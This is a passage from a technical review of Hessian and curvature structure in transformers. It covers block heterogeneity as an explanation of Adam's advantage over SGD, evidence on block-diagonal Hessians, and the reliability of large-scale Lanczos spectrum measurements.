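Ormaniec and colleagues tested the predicted powers on a single GPT-2 block that predicted the digits of sums, using cross-entropy loss. Without normalization, the value block grew with the square of the input size, as predicted. The query block's Gauss-Newton part grew with the sixth power, but the full block grew with the fifth, so the part outside Gauss-Newton dominated. At initialization, typical entries of the query block were about 100 times smaller than those of the value block.

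Removing the softmax largely eliminated this difference. Without it, the layer's output is a product that contains the inputs three times and each weight matrix once, so the derivative with respect to any of these matrices has three factors of the inputs.

However, current language models normalize the inputs to attention. When Ormaniec and colleagues added this normalization, the blocks no longer grew with the input size, and all the fitted powers were between −1.3 and −0.6. Input size can therefore explain much less of the difference between blocks in a real model than in the bare layer. The blocks still depend on the covariance C and on the normalization weights, which now set the size of the inputs. If those weights shrink during training, curvature should fall faster in the query and key blocks than in the value block, as long as the attention pattern and the other weights stay the same.

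### Parameter norms

In *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, Wang and colleagues explain the high curvature of the normalization parameters differently. A transformer multiplies many of its parameters together, and the derivative of a product is largest with respect to its smallest factor. In a toy model with output ab, where a = 2 and b = 0.5, the Gauss-Newton curvature is b² = 0.25 for a and a² = 4 for b, so b is 4 times smaller than a but has 16 times the curvature.

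The same happens in an MLP that has no bias terms and uses ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The MLP's output grows by 1% if we enlarge any one of the up matrix, the down matrix, or the normalization weights before the MLP by 1%. These changes have the same effect on the loss, but a 1% change is a shorter step for a block with a smaller norm (the square root of the sum of its squared parameters). The slope of the loss in the direction that enlarges a block is therefore inversely proportional to the block's norm, and the Gauss-Newton curvature is inversely proportional to the norm squared.

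Wang and colleagues extend this to all directions with an upper bound. Within one layer, a block's average curvature is at most of order

K / (N‖θ‖²),

where N is the number of parameters in the block, ‖θ‖ is its norm, and K is the same for the normalization weights and both MLP matrices. They found that the norm of the normalization weights gradually fell during training and stayed below the norms of the weight matrices.

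The parameter count matters at least as much as the norm. In GPT-2, the normalization layer before an MLP has 768 weights, while the up matrix has about 2.4 million. Even if both had the same norm, the bound for the normalization weights would be about 3,000 times higher, because the same total is spread over far fewer parameters.

But an upper bound shows only that normalization parameters could be steep, not that they are. A proof would need a lower bound on their curvature, or evidence that the bounds are equally tight for all blocks. The bounds also don't explain why the query-key group is flatter than the value-output group, because K differs between those two groups. Wang and colleagues rely on the attention-layer theory for that comparison.

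### Token frequency

*Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) traces Adam's advantage to the data. A few tokens are very common, but there are so many rare tokens that together they make up a large share of the text.

At a position with final vector h, token k's row of the unembedding has curvature pₖ(1 − pₖ)hhᵀ, where pₖ is the token's predicted probability. Before training, every token has about the same probability, so every row has about the same curvature. Once the model predicts token k where it belongs and almost nowhere else, only those positions contribute. If they make up a fraction πₖ of the text and the model gives the token probability p there, the row's curvature is about πₖp(1 − p) times the average of hhᵀ over those positions. A token that makes up 5% of the text then has about 100 times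 the curvature of one that makes up 0.05%, if p and the final vectors are similar for both.

The gradient for the row is also proportional to πₖ. Adam divides by the size of the gradient, so it updates the rows of common and rare tokens by similar amounts, while gradient descent moves the rare tokens' rows very slowly. The proportionality fails for tokens rarer than about one over the vocabulary size, because the small probabilities the model gives them elsewhere also matter.

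When Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all of them. They reproduced this pattern in image classifiers by adding about 10,000 new classes to a dataset of handwritten digits. To make the new classes, they copied images and drew a different barcode in the corner for each class. Each new class had 5 examples, compared with about 5,000 for each digit, and together the new classes made up half of the data. A convolutional network reached zero loss on the original digits with either optimizer. It also learned the new classes with Adam, but learned almost nothing about them with gradient descent.

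The gap also appeared when every step used the full dataset, so sampling noise is not the cause. It appeared in a linear model with random inputs too, where differences between weight matrices can't be the cause because the model has only one. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD, which supports the explanation.

Token frequency explains differences between the rows of the unembedding, and perhaps of the embedding, but it doesn't directly explain why attention and MLP matrices differ. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that parameters in the middle of a network could have a similar imbalance if each responds to a feature of the data and some features are rare. They haven't shown this, and they don't claim imbalance is the only reason for Adam's advantage.

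### What a single learning rate costs

Suppose two parameters in separate blocks, a and b, both start at 1 and the loss is ½(1000a² + b²). Gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below 2/1000. The best single learning rate is 2/1001, which shrinks both parameters by only 0.2% per step, so reducing them a hundredfold takes about 2,300 steps. With separate learning rates of 0.001 for a and 1 for b, both reach zero in one step.

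This example shows that a wide range of curvatures slows gradient descent, whether or not the range is related to the blocks. To separate the two, suppose the eigenvalues are 1000, 1000, 1 and 1, and there are two blocks with two parameters each. If one block has both large eigenvalues and the other has both small ones, one learning rate per block is enough to solve the problem in a single step. But if each block has one large and one small eigenvalue, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both blocks are the matrix with rows (500.5, 499.5) and (499.5, 500.5). All four parameters then have the same individual curvature, 500.5, so scaling each parameter by its own curvature doesn't help. Gradient descent with a single learning rate needs the same 2,300 steps in both arrangements.

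So block heterogeneity lets Adam correct gradient descent's slowness, but it doesn't make gradient descent slower. Zhang makes the same point in the 2026 thesis summary, where the arrangement of the intermediate eigenvalues affects Adam but not gradient descent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on two problems with the same nine eigenvalues, split into three blocks. In the heterogeneous problem, the blocks had eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3; 99, 100 and 101; and 4998, 4999 and 5000. In the homogeneous problem, each block had one eigenvalue from each of these groups. Adam was much faster than gradient descent on the heterogeneous problem and about as fast on the homogeneous one. This is the cleanest evidence for the explanation because the two problems differ only in how the eigenvalues are grouped.

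They also proved a bound for a simplified Adam that has no momentum and never changes its initial divisors. Gradient descent can need a number of steps proportional to κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, which is 5,000 here. For the simplified Adam, the corresponding figure is at most about r times the largest such ratio within any one block, where r depends on the starting point. In simulations, r was below 1,000 at least two thirds of the time. Zhang and colleagues take the ratio within blocks to be about 1 and conclude that Adam could be five times faster. But the block with eigenvalues 1, 2 and 3 has a ratio of 3, so with r at 1,000 the bound implies a speedup of only about 1.7 times.

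Adam's divisors made the problem worse inside each block, raising the ratio of largest to smallest eigenvalue by a factor of 7 to 19 on average. The benefit came entirely from matching the step sizes to the different scales of the blocks.

### Evidence from neural networks

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect in networks without attention. They trained a four-layer MLP on handwritten digits and multiplied each layer's output by a constant c, raising c from 1 to 15 to increase heterogeneity. For each value, they tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and recorded the best test accuracy after one pass through the data. SGD's accuracy fell as c increased, while Adam's was unaffected.

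This experiment doesn't isolate heterogeneity. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying all four layers' outputs by c multiplies the logits by c⁴, wherever the factors are applied. At the same predicted probabilities, this multiplies the Gauss-Newton curvature of every weight matrix by c⁸, or about 2.6 billion for c = 15. SGD would then need a much smaller learning rate, possibly below the range tested, while Adam largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient. SGD could therefore fail even if the relative differences between blocks stayed the same. Repeating the experiment with a wider range of learning rates, or with a different constant for each layer while keeping their product fixed, would be more informative.

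MLP-Mixer is a more natural example of block heterogeneity without attention. SGD lagged behind Adam there too, so attention is not necessary for the gap.

If differences between blocks explain why SGD trails Adam, the gap should be smaller for a pretrained GPT-2, whose blocks differ less than those of an untrained one. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 on instruction data, SGD was slower than Adam but reached a similar loss. SGD also did better on the image transformer ViT-base when it replaced Adam halfway through training than when it was used from the start. Both results fit the explanation, but pretraining changes much more than the differences between blocks. For example, a pretrained model has already learned its rare tokens, so the token-frequency account also predicts a smaller gap.

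The two accounts conflict most clearly over image transformers, because the classes in ImageNet are about equally common. Kunstner and colleagues found that SGD and Adam performed similarly on ImageNet, and that a gap appeared only when they made the classes imbalanced. Zhang and colleagues found that SGD did significantly worse when training ViT-base on ImageNet, even after they tuned SGD's learning rate. ViT-base also had the largest differences between blocks of any model they measured. If SGD can match Adam on ViT-base, large differences between blocks are not enough to cause a gap, and if it can't, a gap doesn't require imbalanced classes. The two groups used different learning rate schedules (constant and cosine), so a good first test would be to train the same model with both.

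Zhang and colleagues consider heterogeneity "at least one important cause" of the gap, but not the only one. The quadratic problems support a causal role in principle, but the neural network experiments mainly show that heterogeneity and the gap tend to occur together.

### Adam-mini and blockwise learning rates

If Adam helps by matching step sizes to blocks, it may not need a separate step size for every parameter. Zhang describes Adam-mini, an optimizer based on this idea, which averages the squared gradients within each block and uses one divisor for the whole block. Query and key matrices have one block per attention head, and other matrices have one per row.

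For a model with 13 billion parameters, Adam's running averages of the gradient and of the squared gradient take up about 104 gigabytes. Adam-mini removes at least 99.9% of the squared-gradient averages, which saves about half of this memory. In models with 39 million to 1 billion parameters, it closely matched the results of AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay. A benchmark by researchers at Stanford reproduced this result.

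Wang and colleagues instead kept AdamW's separate step sizes and added a learning rate multiplier for each type of block. They left the learning rate of the normalization parameters unchanged, because the steepest directions limit stability, and raised the others to speed up training along flat directions. The multipliers were 10 for the embedding, 8 for query-key, 6 for the MLP and 4 for value-output. Models with 0.12 to 1.1 billion parameters then reached the same loss in about half as many steps. Retuned multipliers also made Adam-mini about twice as fast.

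They tested the contributions of different blocks in a model with 250 million parameters:

| Learning rates raised for | Final loss |
|---|---|
| none | 2.834 |
| embedding | 2.818 |
| embedding and MLP | 2.791 |
| embedding, MLP, query-key and value-output | 2.784 |
| normalization only (doubled) | 2.837 |

The MLP contributed the most, probably because it has the most parameters.

The success of these optimizers is only weak evidence for the explanation behind them, because other explanations predict it too. For example, Adam-mini uses a separate step size for each row of the unembedding, and each row belongs to one token. Separate step sizes for each token would also help if the token-frequency account were right. Adam-mini's results show that a transformer doesn't need different step sizes within a row or head, but they don't show why it needs different ones between rows or heads.

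The blockwise learning rates are even less specific evidence. Wang and colleagues chose the multipliers by hand in one small experiment, because this worked better than setting them in proportion to the measured curvature. The chosen multipliers follow the order of the curvatures, but training also sped up with other multipliers they tried. They did not report a run with the same multiplier for every block except normalization. If such a run did equally well, it would suggest that the normalization parameters limit the learning rate of all the other blocks, and that the ranking of those other blocks matters little. Because the speedup is relative to AdamW, it shows that Adam leaves some differences between blocks uncorrected, but it does not show that Adam beats SGD by correcting such differences.

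### The explanation as of 2026

Zhang now attributes Adam's advantage to the combination of a nearly block-diagonal Hessian in transformers and very different spectra across its blocks. Adam's separate step sizes work poorly when every parameter interacts strongly with every other, and Adam is slower than gradient descent on random quadratic problems of that kind.

The thesis summary also treats the other accounts as partial sources of heterogeneity instead of rivals. It attributes differences within the output layer to token frequency and differences within attention to the softmax. This makes the explanation more plausible but harder to test. If differences between single rows count as block heterogeneity, then the gap in the linear model is an example of block heterogeneity, even though it seemed to show that such heterogeneity was unnecessary.

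Convolutional networks remain a problem for the explanation. Zhang writes that why Adam has no advantage on them is still largely an open question. Their blocks have similar spectra, which would be enough to explain the lack of advantage if their Hessians are also close to block-diagonal. If their Hessians are dense, Adam's step sizes would be ineffective for a different reason. Zhang has not checked which kind of Hessian they have, because doing so might require training much larger convolutional networks.

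## Is a transformer's Hessian close to block-diagonal?

A matrix is block-diagonal if every entry that links two different blocks is zero. Zhang's account of Adam's advantage and the many methods that treat each layer separately depend on the Hessian being close to block-diagonal. The results of two studies seem to conflict on whether it is. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks* that the entries between blocks become relatively small in simple networks as the number of classes grows. They suggest that this carries over to language models, whose vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens. Granziol and Juarev multiplied the Hessians of two language models by a random vector and found that the entries between blocks dominated the result.

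In the theorem, a block contains the weights of a single neuron, while Granziol and Juarev treat a whole transformer layer as one block.

### Single neurons as blocks

The simplest case in the theorem is a linear classifier, which has one row of weights per class. With cross-entropy loss, the block for row i is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xxᵀ over the data, where x is the input. The block that links rows i and j is the average of −pᵢpⱼxxᵀ. Before training, each of the C classes has a probability of about 1/C, so the linking block is smaller by a factor of about

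(1/C²) / ((1/C)(1 − 1/C)) = 1/(C − 1).

With two classes, the linking block is as large as the others. With 100 classes its relative size is 1%, and with GPT-2's vocabulary it would be 0.002%.

The theorem makes this precise for Gaussian inputs and random initial weights, as the number of examples and the input dimension grow in proportion. It measures each block by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It also covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, with hidden weights grouped by neuron and output weights grouped by class. With C classes, the norm of the off-diagonal blocks relative to the diagonal ones falls as 1/C in the output layer and as 1/√C in the hidden layer. The hidden-layer rate is slower because the block linking hidden neurons i and j is scaled by a sum of C products of output weights, vᵢvⱼ. These products have random signs and partly cancel,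 so their sum grows like √C, while a neuron's own block is scaled by a sum of squares that grows like C.

Ronan Collobert noticed the block pattern in 2004 and attributed it to cross-entropy loss, because training drives the factor p(1 − p) toward zero. Dong and colleagues point out that this factor multiplies both the diagonal and off-diagonal blocks, and they prove that the pattern also appears with squared-error loss. They present a large number of classes as a sufficient cause of the pattern, but not the only one.

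The theorem applies only at initialization. A trained language model often puts most of its probability on a few tokens, and if two tokens get ½ each, pᵢpⱼ and pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) both equal ¼, as with two classes. But most pairs of tokens are rarely both likely at the same position, so most linking blocks should stay small when averaged over a text. When Dong and colleagues trained a network with 8 hidden neurons and 500 classes, the pattern within each layer lasted until training converged. Zhang reports a similar pattern within a transformer's weight matrices, with one block per head or row, as in Adam-mini.

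Dong and colleagues conjecture that in deeper networks, a layer's fan-out takes the place of the number of classes, C. This could make the block-diagonal pattern much weaker in a transformer's MLP than in its output layer. For squared error with plenty of data, the theorem implies that a block linking two hidden neurons has about 1/(4C) of the squared norm of a neuron's own block. GPT-2's up matrix has 3,072 neurons, and each feeds 768 coordinates. If 768 replaces C, each linking block has only about 1/3,072 of the squared norm of the neuron's own block, but each neuron has 3,071 of them, so together they are about as large as its own block. This goes well beyond what the theorem covers, but it shows how a matrix can look block-diagonal in a plot and still have half of its squared norm outside the blocks.

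### Entries between layers

The theorem also leaves out the entries that link the hidden layer to the output layer. With cross-entropy loss, Dong and colleagues saw these entries form regular stripes at initialization, which faded during training. They calculated that the stripes are proportional to an average that contains the prediction errors p − y, so the stripes shrink as the model learns. In a four-layer network, Zhang also saw the entries between distant layers start out dense and then fade.

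The stripes belong to the remainder of the Hessian, the part that the prediction errors multiply. The Gauss-Newton matrix also links layers, and it doesn't vanish when the fit is perfect. In a model with loss ½(ab − 1)², where a and b stand for two layers, the error is zero at a = b = 1, but the entry that links a and b is 1, as large as the diagonal entries.

Zhang (2025), in a talk also titled *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, describes the leftover part as noise of order 1/C. Each entry may therefore be tiny, but in a deep model each layer has many more Hessian entries linking it to other layers than entries within its own block.

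### Multiplying by a random vector

Granziol and Juarev measured the combined effect of all the Hessian entries that link different layers. They drew a random unit vector v and estimated Hv with finite differences. For each layer, they then set the entries of v outside that layer to zero and multiplied by H again. Within the layer's own coordinates, this masked product contains only the layer's own curvature, while Hv also contains the contributions of all the other parameters. The relative error is the length of the difference between the two products in those coordinates, divided by the length of Hv there. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the relative error would be 0 and the cosine of the angle between the two would be 1.

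| Model | Data | Layers | Relative error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.6B | WikiText | 28 | 0.941 ± 0.059 | 0.311 ± 0.120 |
| DeepSeek coder, 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | code | 24 | 1.214 ± 0.150 | 0.004 ± 0.127 |

The Qwen result does not require the entries between layers to be larger than those within them. Suppose that the model has 28 layers of equal size, and that the typical (root-mean-square) entry between layers is r times the typical entry within a layer. Write w for the layer's own contribution and c for the contribution of the other 27 layers. Because the parts of v in different layers are independent, the squared length of c is about 27r² times that of w, and the two are roughly perpendicular. This gives

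relative error = √(27r² / (1 + 27r²)) and cosine = 1/√(1 + 27r²).

With r = 0.53, the error is 0.94 and the cosine is 0.34, close to the measured values. So entries between layers about half as large as those within layers are enough to explain the Qwen result. Even r = 0.2 would give an error of 0.72.

The squared error of 0.89 is roughly the share of a layer's squared entries that lies outside its own block. A layer-by-layer approximation of Qwen's Hessian would therefore omit most of the matrix by this measure. But the sum of all squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, so the largest eigenvalues dominate it. A few top eigenvectors spread over all the layers could be enough to make the share outside the blocks this large. The test therefore can't show whether the tail of the spectrum is also far from block-diagonal.

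### Samples of single entries

Measurements of individual entries also suggest a simple structure. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) reports that the exact Hessian of a small subset of a language model's parameters is approximately diagonal. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) sampled 100 weights from each matrix of LLaMA3-8B and found that the diagonal entries of an approximate Hessian were orders of magnitude larger than the off-diagonal ones. Both papers use these results to justify ignoring the off-diagonal entries.

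A small sample of a Hessian block doesn't show how many off-diagonal entries the full block has. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights, so each row of its Hessian block has one diagonal entry and almost 16.8 million others. If the others are typically 1,000 times smaller than the diagonal entry, their squares still add up to about 17 times its square. They would have to be more than about 4,000 times smaller for their squares to add up to less than the square of the diagonal entry.

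In *CommuteProp* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning a model split across machines, the median entry between blocks of Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 7% of the median within blocks. If r were 0.07 for all pairs of layers in a 28-layer model, the relative error would be 0.34, far below the 0.94 that Granziol and Juarev measured in a smaller Qwen model. But a few large entries can dominate a root mean square without affecting the median, and the largest entry between blocks was about half the size of the largest within blocks. The blocks may also have been larger than single layers. Computing the root mean square for both kinds of entry would make the two measurements easier to compare.

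### The fine-tuned model

Granziol and Juarev interpret the near-zero cosine in the DeepSeek model as strong coupling between layers. Numerical noise seems a more likely explanation, but they did not test it.

For any Hessian, w and c are perpendicular on average over random vectors, because flipping the sign of v in every other layer flips c and leaves w unchanged. The full result, w + c, should therefore overlap with w. A relative error of 1.214 and a cosine of zero would together mean that w is about 0.69 times as long as w + c. If the products were exact, we would then expect a cosine of about 0.69. For the cosine to be zero, c would have to cancel the overlap almost exactly in most of the 24 layers, which is very unlikely by chance.

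Noise easily produces this pattern, because two vectors made up mostly of independent errors have a cosine near zero and a relative error above one. If they were pure noise of equal length, the relative error would be √2 (about 1.41). The measured value is lower, so the full product may contain some real signal from other layers.

The sizes of the differences between the two results also suggest noise, averaging 0.0044 for DeepSeek and 0.082 for Qwen. Granziol and Juarev estimate a typical error of about 0.01 for finite-difference products in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, and about 0.00001 in 32-bit arithmetic. They say the fine-tuning setup used mixed precision, but do not state which precision they used for the products in this test. They derive error formulas and running times in their appendices, but do not repeat the block test there at a higher precision or with another step size.

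The cosine was much higher in DeepSeek's last layer. Granziol and Juarev attribute this to the absence of later layers that could mix its effects. It could also mean that the last layer's curvature was large enough to stand out from the noise.

Multiplication by H is linear, so the masked products for all the layers, plus one for any parameters outside them, must add up to Hv. Checking this would need almost no additional computation. If the sum were far from Hv, we could infer little about coupling from the DeepSeek numbers. The Qwen result is more reliable, because its average difference is about eight times the estimated bfloat16 error and its error and cosine fit the formulas above.

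### Methods that ignore cross-layer curvature

Granziol and Juarev argue that their results undermine K-FAC optimizers, influence functions based on K-FAC, and GPTQ, a method that quantizes small groups of weights separately. They did not test these methods, and a large error in Hv does not affect all of them equally.

The change in loss from quantization depends on dᵀHd, where d is the vector of rounding errors. For two layers P and Q, the cross-layer curvature contributes d_Pᵀ H_PQ d_Q to this change. If the rounding errors in the two layers are independent and average zero, this term also averages zero, however large H_PQ is. A layer-by-layer approximation can therefore predict the change in loss fairly well even when its Hessian-vector products Hv are almost completely wrong.

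In practice the cancellation may be incomplete. Yusupov and colleagues rounded pairs of matrix types to 4 bits and subtracted the damage each type caused alone. Among pairs of one attention and one MLP matrix type, the extra damage was largest for those that included the value projection. They also compressed all the MLP matrices and then fine-tuned one type of attention matrix at a time. Tuning the value projection recovered the most performance, while tuning the query or key matrices helped little. These results suggest that quantization methods could gain from treating some matrices together. But the results don't isolate cross-layer curvature, because each pair includes matrices in the same layer and 4-bit rounding may be too large a change for the quadratic formula to hold.

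*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) compared training with the full Gauss-Newton matrix to training with a layerwise version that ignores all curvature between layers, using transformers with up to 150 million parameters. At each step, the full method built a quadratic approximation of the loss, minimized it approximately with another optimizer, and chose how far to move with a line search. With very large batches, the full method reached the target loss in 54 steps and the layerwise version in 78. SOAP, a strong practical optimizer that uses a less computationally intensive approximation within each layer, took 292.

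Zhang cites this study as evidence that ignoring cross-layer curvature does negligible harm. The layerwise version needed 44% more steps than the full version, but it kept about 90% of the reduction in steps relative to SOAP. Most of SOAP's disadvantage therefore seems to come from its approximation within layers. An optimizer can make progress despite errors in the curvature because it computes a new gradient at every step, and here the line search also limited bad steps. The comparison used the Gauss-Newton matrix, so it doesn't measure the effect of including the rest of the Hessian.

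Influence functions have no later step to correct a mistake, and inverting the curvature matrix can magnify the effect of leaving out the entries that link layers. Suppose two layers have one parameter each, both with curvature 1, and the entry that links them is 0.9. The matrix has eigenvalues 1.9 along (1, 1) and 0.1 along (1, −1), so its inverse multiplies vectors in these directions by about 0.53 and 10. The layerwise inverse ignores the 0.9 and multiplies both by 1, which is ten times too small along (1, −1).

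These methods usually add a constant, called damping, to the diagonal before inverting, which makes the mistake much smaller. With a damping of 1, the correct factors are 0.34 and 0.91, and the layerwise factor is 0.5. Influence scores may also remain useful for ranking training examples when their absolute sizes are wrong. Researchers could check whether the ranking holds in a language model by solving for the scores in a small transformer with full Hessian-vector products or Gauss-Newton products and comparing them with the layerwise scores at the same damping.

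## What has been measured in models with billions of parameters, and how far can it be trusted?

Hessian or Fisher spectra have now been measured in models with up to 120 billion parameters, but the runs on the largest models took only about 10 Lanczos steps. So few steps can locate some of the most extreme eigenvalues but provide little information about the rest. By comparison, Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 Hessian-vector products to resolve the tail of the Hessian spectrum in a 168-million-parameter model.

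### Obstacles at scale

The first difficulty is that a large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so developers usually split every parameter matrix across many, a method called sharding. According to PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), the GPUs assemble a layer's full parameters just before they need them and free the memory afterwards. They then add up their gradients, and each keeps only its own slice. An exact Hessian-vector product differentiates the gradient computation, so the software needs an unbroken record of that computation. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_sharded_data_parallel* warns that the original version of this tool does not work with such second derivatives.

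Attention causes a separate problem because PyTorch's fast attention programs don't provide second derivatives. These programs save memory by never storing the full table of attention weights, whose size grows with the square of the text length. An exact product has to use a slower version that stores the table. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) removed much of this obstacle by computing the second derivatives exactly in small tiles. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 4,096 tokens, it cut the peak memory of a full second-order step from 129 to 60 gigabytes and the time from 0.57 to 0.37 seconds. But its whole-model benchmarks used models that fit on one GPU, so sharding remains a problem.

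The third obstacle is storing the Lanczos vectors, each of which has one entry per parameter. In 32-bit precision, 1,200 vectors take up about 0.8 terabytes for 168 million parameters, 34 terabytes for 7 billion and 576 terabytes for 120 billion, which would fill 7,200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Disks could hold the vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model, but reorthogonalization compares each new vector with all the earlier ones, so even one pass per step would mean reading about 20,000 terabytes over the run.

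Computation is less of an obstacle for large models than for small ones, where one deep run can take more computation than training. If each matrix-vector product takes as much computation as two gradients, 1,200 products over 10 million tokens take as much as gradients on 24 billion tokens. That is 0.6% of the 4 trillion tokens in the first training stage of OLMo-2 7B.

### Hessian-vector products from two gradients

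Granziol and Juarev avoid second derivatives by computing ordinary gradients at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ (∇L(θ + εv) − ∇L(θ − εv)) / 2ε,

where v has length one and ε is the step size. Each GPU shifts its own slice of the parameters, and the usual sharded software computes both gradients with fast attention.

Using a point on each side of θ cancels the largest error term. In the two-parameter model with loss ½(ab − 1)², the product of H and the vector (1, 1) is (2, 2) at a = b = 1. With a step of 0.1 in each parameter, a one-sided difference gives 2.31 for each entry, while the two-sided difference gives 2.01.

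The remaining error from higher-order terms is proportional to ε², while the rounding error that Pearlmutter pointed out is proportional to 1/ε. If u is the relative precision of the arithmetic, g is the length of the gradient and D measures the fourth derivatives of the loss along v, the total error is at most about

ε²D/6 + ug/ε.

The error is smallest when the step ε is roughly (ug/D)^(1/3), and it is then proportional to u^(2/3). If g and D are both near one, the best step in 32-bit arithmetic is about 0.005, with an error near 0.00002. In bfloat16, which has much lower precision, the best step is about 0.16 and the error is about 0.02.

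In real models, g and D are not equal to 1, so the best step can be very different. Granziol and Juarev tested several steps on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, using text from its training set, the Pile. They found clear outlier eigenvalues for steps between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 and 0.01, the outliers disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. A step of 0.01 was therefore too large, although the rough estimate for 32-bit arithmetic allows it.

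Rounding noise alone can produce a random-looking spectrum. Suppose each computed product is an independent random vector of length s. With full reorthogonalization, which Granziol and Juarev used on Pythia, the Lanczos matrix T then has diagonal entries close to zero and entries next to the diagonal close to s. Its eigenvalues spread symmetrically between −2s and 2s. Noise can therefore create large negative eigenvalues, and these grow tenfold when ε shrinks tenfold.

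Storing the Lanczos vectors in bfloat16 instead of 32-bit precision barely changed the Pythia-160M spectra. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy with 16-bit storage, but they used a different 16-bit format and were measuring the deep tail. Low-precision storage may be accurate enough for outliers but too coarse for small eigenvalues.

### A 70-billion-parameter model

*HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) computed exact second derivatives by placing whole layers on different GPUs instead of splitting each layer. This keeps the record of the computation intact but leaves most of the GPUs idle at any moment. The largest model measured was a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on the outputs of its own reasoning model. Each run took about three hours on eight GPUs.

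On a quarter of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, ten steps gave Ritz values from −82,222 to 21,408. Nine had magnitudes in the thousands or more, and their weights add up to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to roughly 50 of the 70 billion eigenvalues. The tenth was 0.0145 and represented all the other eigenvalues.

This spike near zero is partly a product of the method. A run of depth 10 can't separate eigenvalues below about 1% of the largest (here, magnitudes below about 800), and negative eigenvalues make the resolution worse. If the eigenvalues followed λₖ = λ₁/k, none would be zero, but only 100 would be at least 1% of the largest, and a short run would merge nearly all the others into a similar spike.

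The spike's position isn't informative either. It was at 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ on 1% of RealNews, a collection of news articles, compared with 0.0145 on WikiText. Granziol suggests that another random starting vector would probably have put the WikiText spike near 10⁻⁶ too, and asks whether such a value counts as zero, since it is about ten times the precision of 32-bit numbers. But that precision is relative, so the rounding error grows with the largest eigenvalue. Halder and colleagues found errors of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ of the largest eigenvalue in their 32-bit products. The same relative error here would be about 0.016, enough to explain the difference between the two spikes. The starting vector is a less likely cause, because with this many parameters it should change the average eigenvalue by only a few millionths.

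Granziol did not repeat the runs with other random vectors or data samples, arguing that the noise averages out in very large matrices. This argument is reasonable for the bulk of the spectrum but not for single outliers. On RealNews, the Ritz value near −72,000 had a weight of 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, about a hundredth of the average expected for one eigenvalue. There may still be an eigenvalue there, since the starting vector could have been almost perpendicular to its eigenvector, but we can't use the weights to determine how many eigenvalues are near that value.

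Granziol limited the number of steps to avoid ghost eigenvalues, several of which appeared within 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. This limit may be too cautious, since Halder and colleagues ran 9,400 steps on a small model despite thousands of ghosts. A run of a few hundred steps on a large model could improve the resolution even without storing all the vectors, although we don't know by how much.

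### A 120-billion-parameter model

For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight GPUs, Granziol and Juarev's finite-difference products took 22 seconds each, compared with 90 seconds for the earlier exact products, even though the new method used larger batches. Doubling the number of GPUs to 16 made products for a model of this size 1.8 times as fast. The other Lanczos operations added less than 2% to the running time. At 22 seconds each, 1,200 products would take about seven and a half hours, so time alone doesn't explain why the runs on large models are so short.

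Their largest model was OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters. They used sequences of 64 tokens from WikiText-2, a step size of 0.0001 and ten Lanczos steps without reorthogonalization. They argue that rounding did not distort the result, because their error bounds are small at this depth and the plot shows no obvious artifacts. But the bounds assume the best step size and independent errors, and they did not report trying other step sizes on this model.

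The step may have been much too small. A vector of length one spread over 120 billion parameters has entries of about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a step of 0.0001 shifts a typical weight by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near 0.02, a common size for a weight, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so rounding would erase most of these shifts. In bfloat16 it would erase almost all of them. On Pythia-160M, the step of 0.00001 that failed shifted a typical weight by about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is more than in the 120-billion-parameter run. To match the shift per weight of the smallest step that worked on Pythia-160M, the larger model would need a step about 27 times as large as the one used in that run.

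The model's architecture is another possible source of error. It sends each token to a few of many "expert" subnetworks, and a tiny change in the weights can change which ones receive it. The gradient then jumps, and dividing by 2ε multiplies the jump by 5,000. Repeating the run with steps of 0.001 and 0.003 would show whether the largest eigenvalues are genuine. Genuine ones should stay about the same as the step grows, while any that come from rounding or jumps should shrink.

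Granziol and Juarev also claim that curvature becomes more stable as models grow. Their evidence is that the spectrum of Pythia-1.4B was fairly consistent for step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.001, while Pythia-160M had clear outliers over the same range. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend with size.

### Measurements at 1 to 7 billion parameters

In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied quantization-aware training, which trains a model while rounding its weights to a few bits. They measured the Hessian of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 200,000 tokens, with 100 Lanczos steps from each of 200 random vectors. In the transformer layers, positive and negative eigenvalues had similar total weight in both the rounded models and the original. The embedding had no negative eigenvalues. One likely reason is that small Llama models use the same matrix for the embedding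 and the unembedding. The logits are linear in the unembedding, so its part of the remainder is zero.

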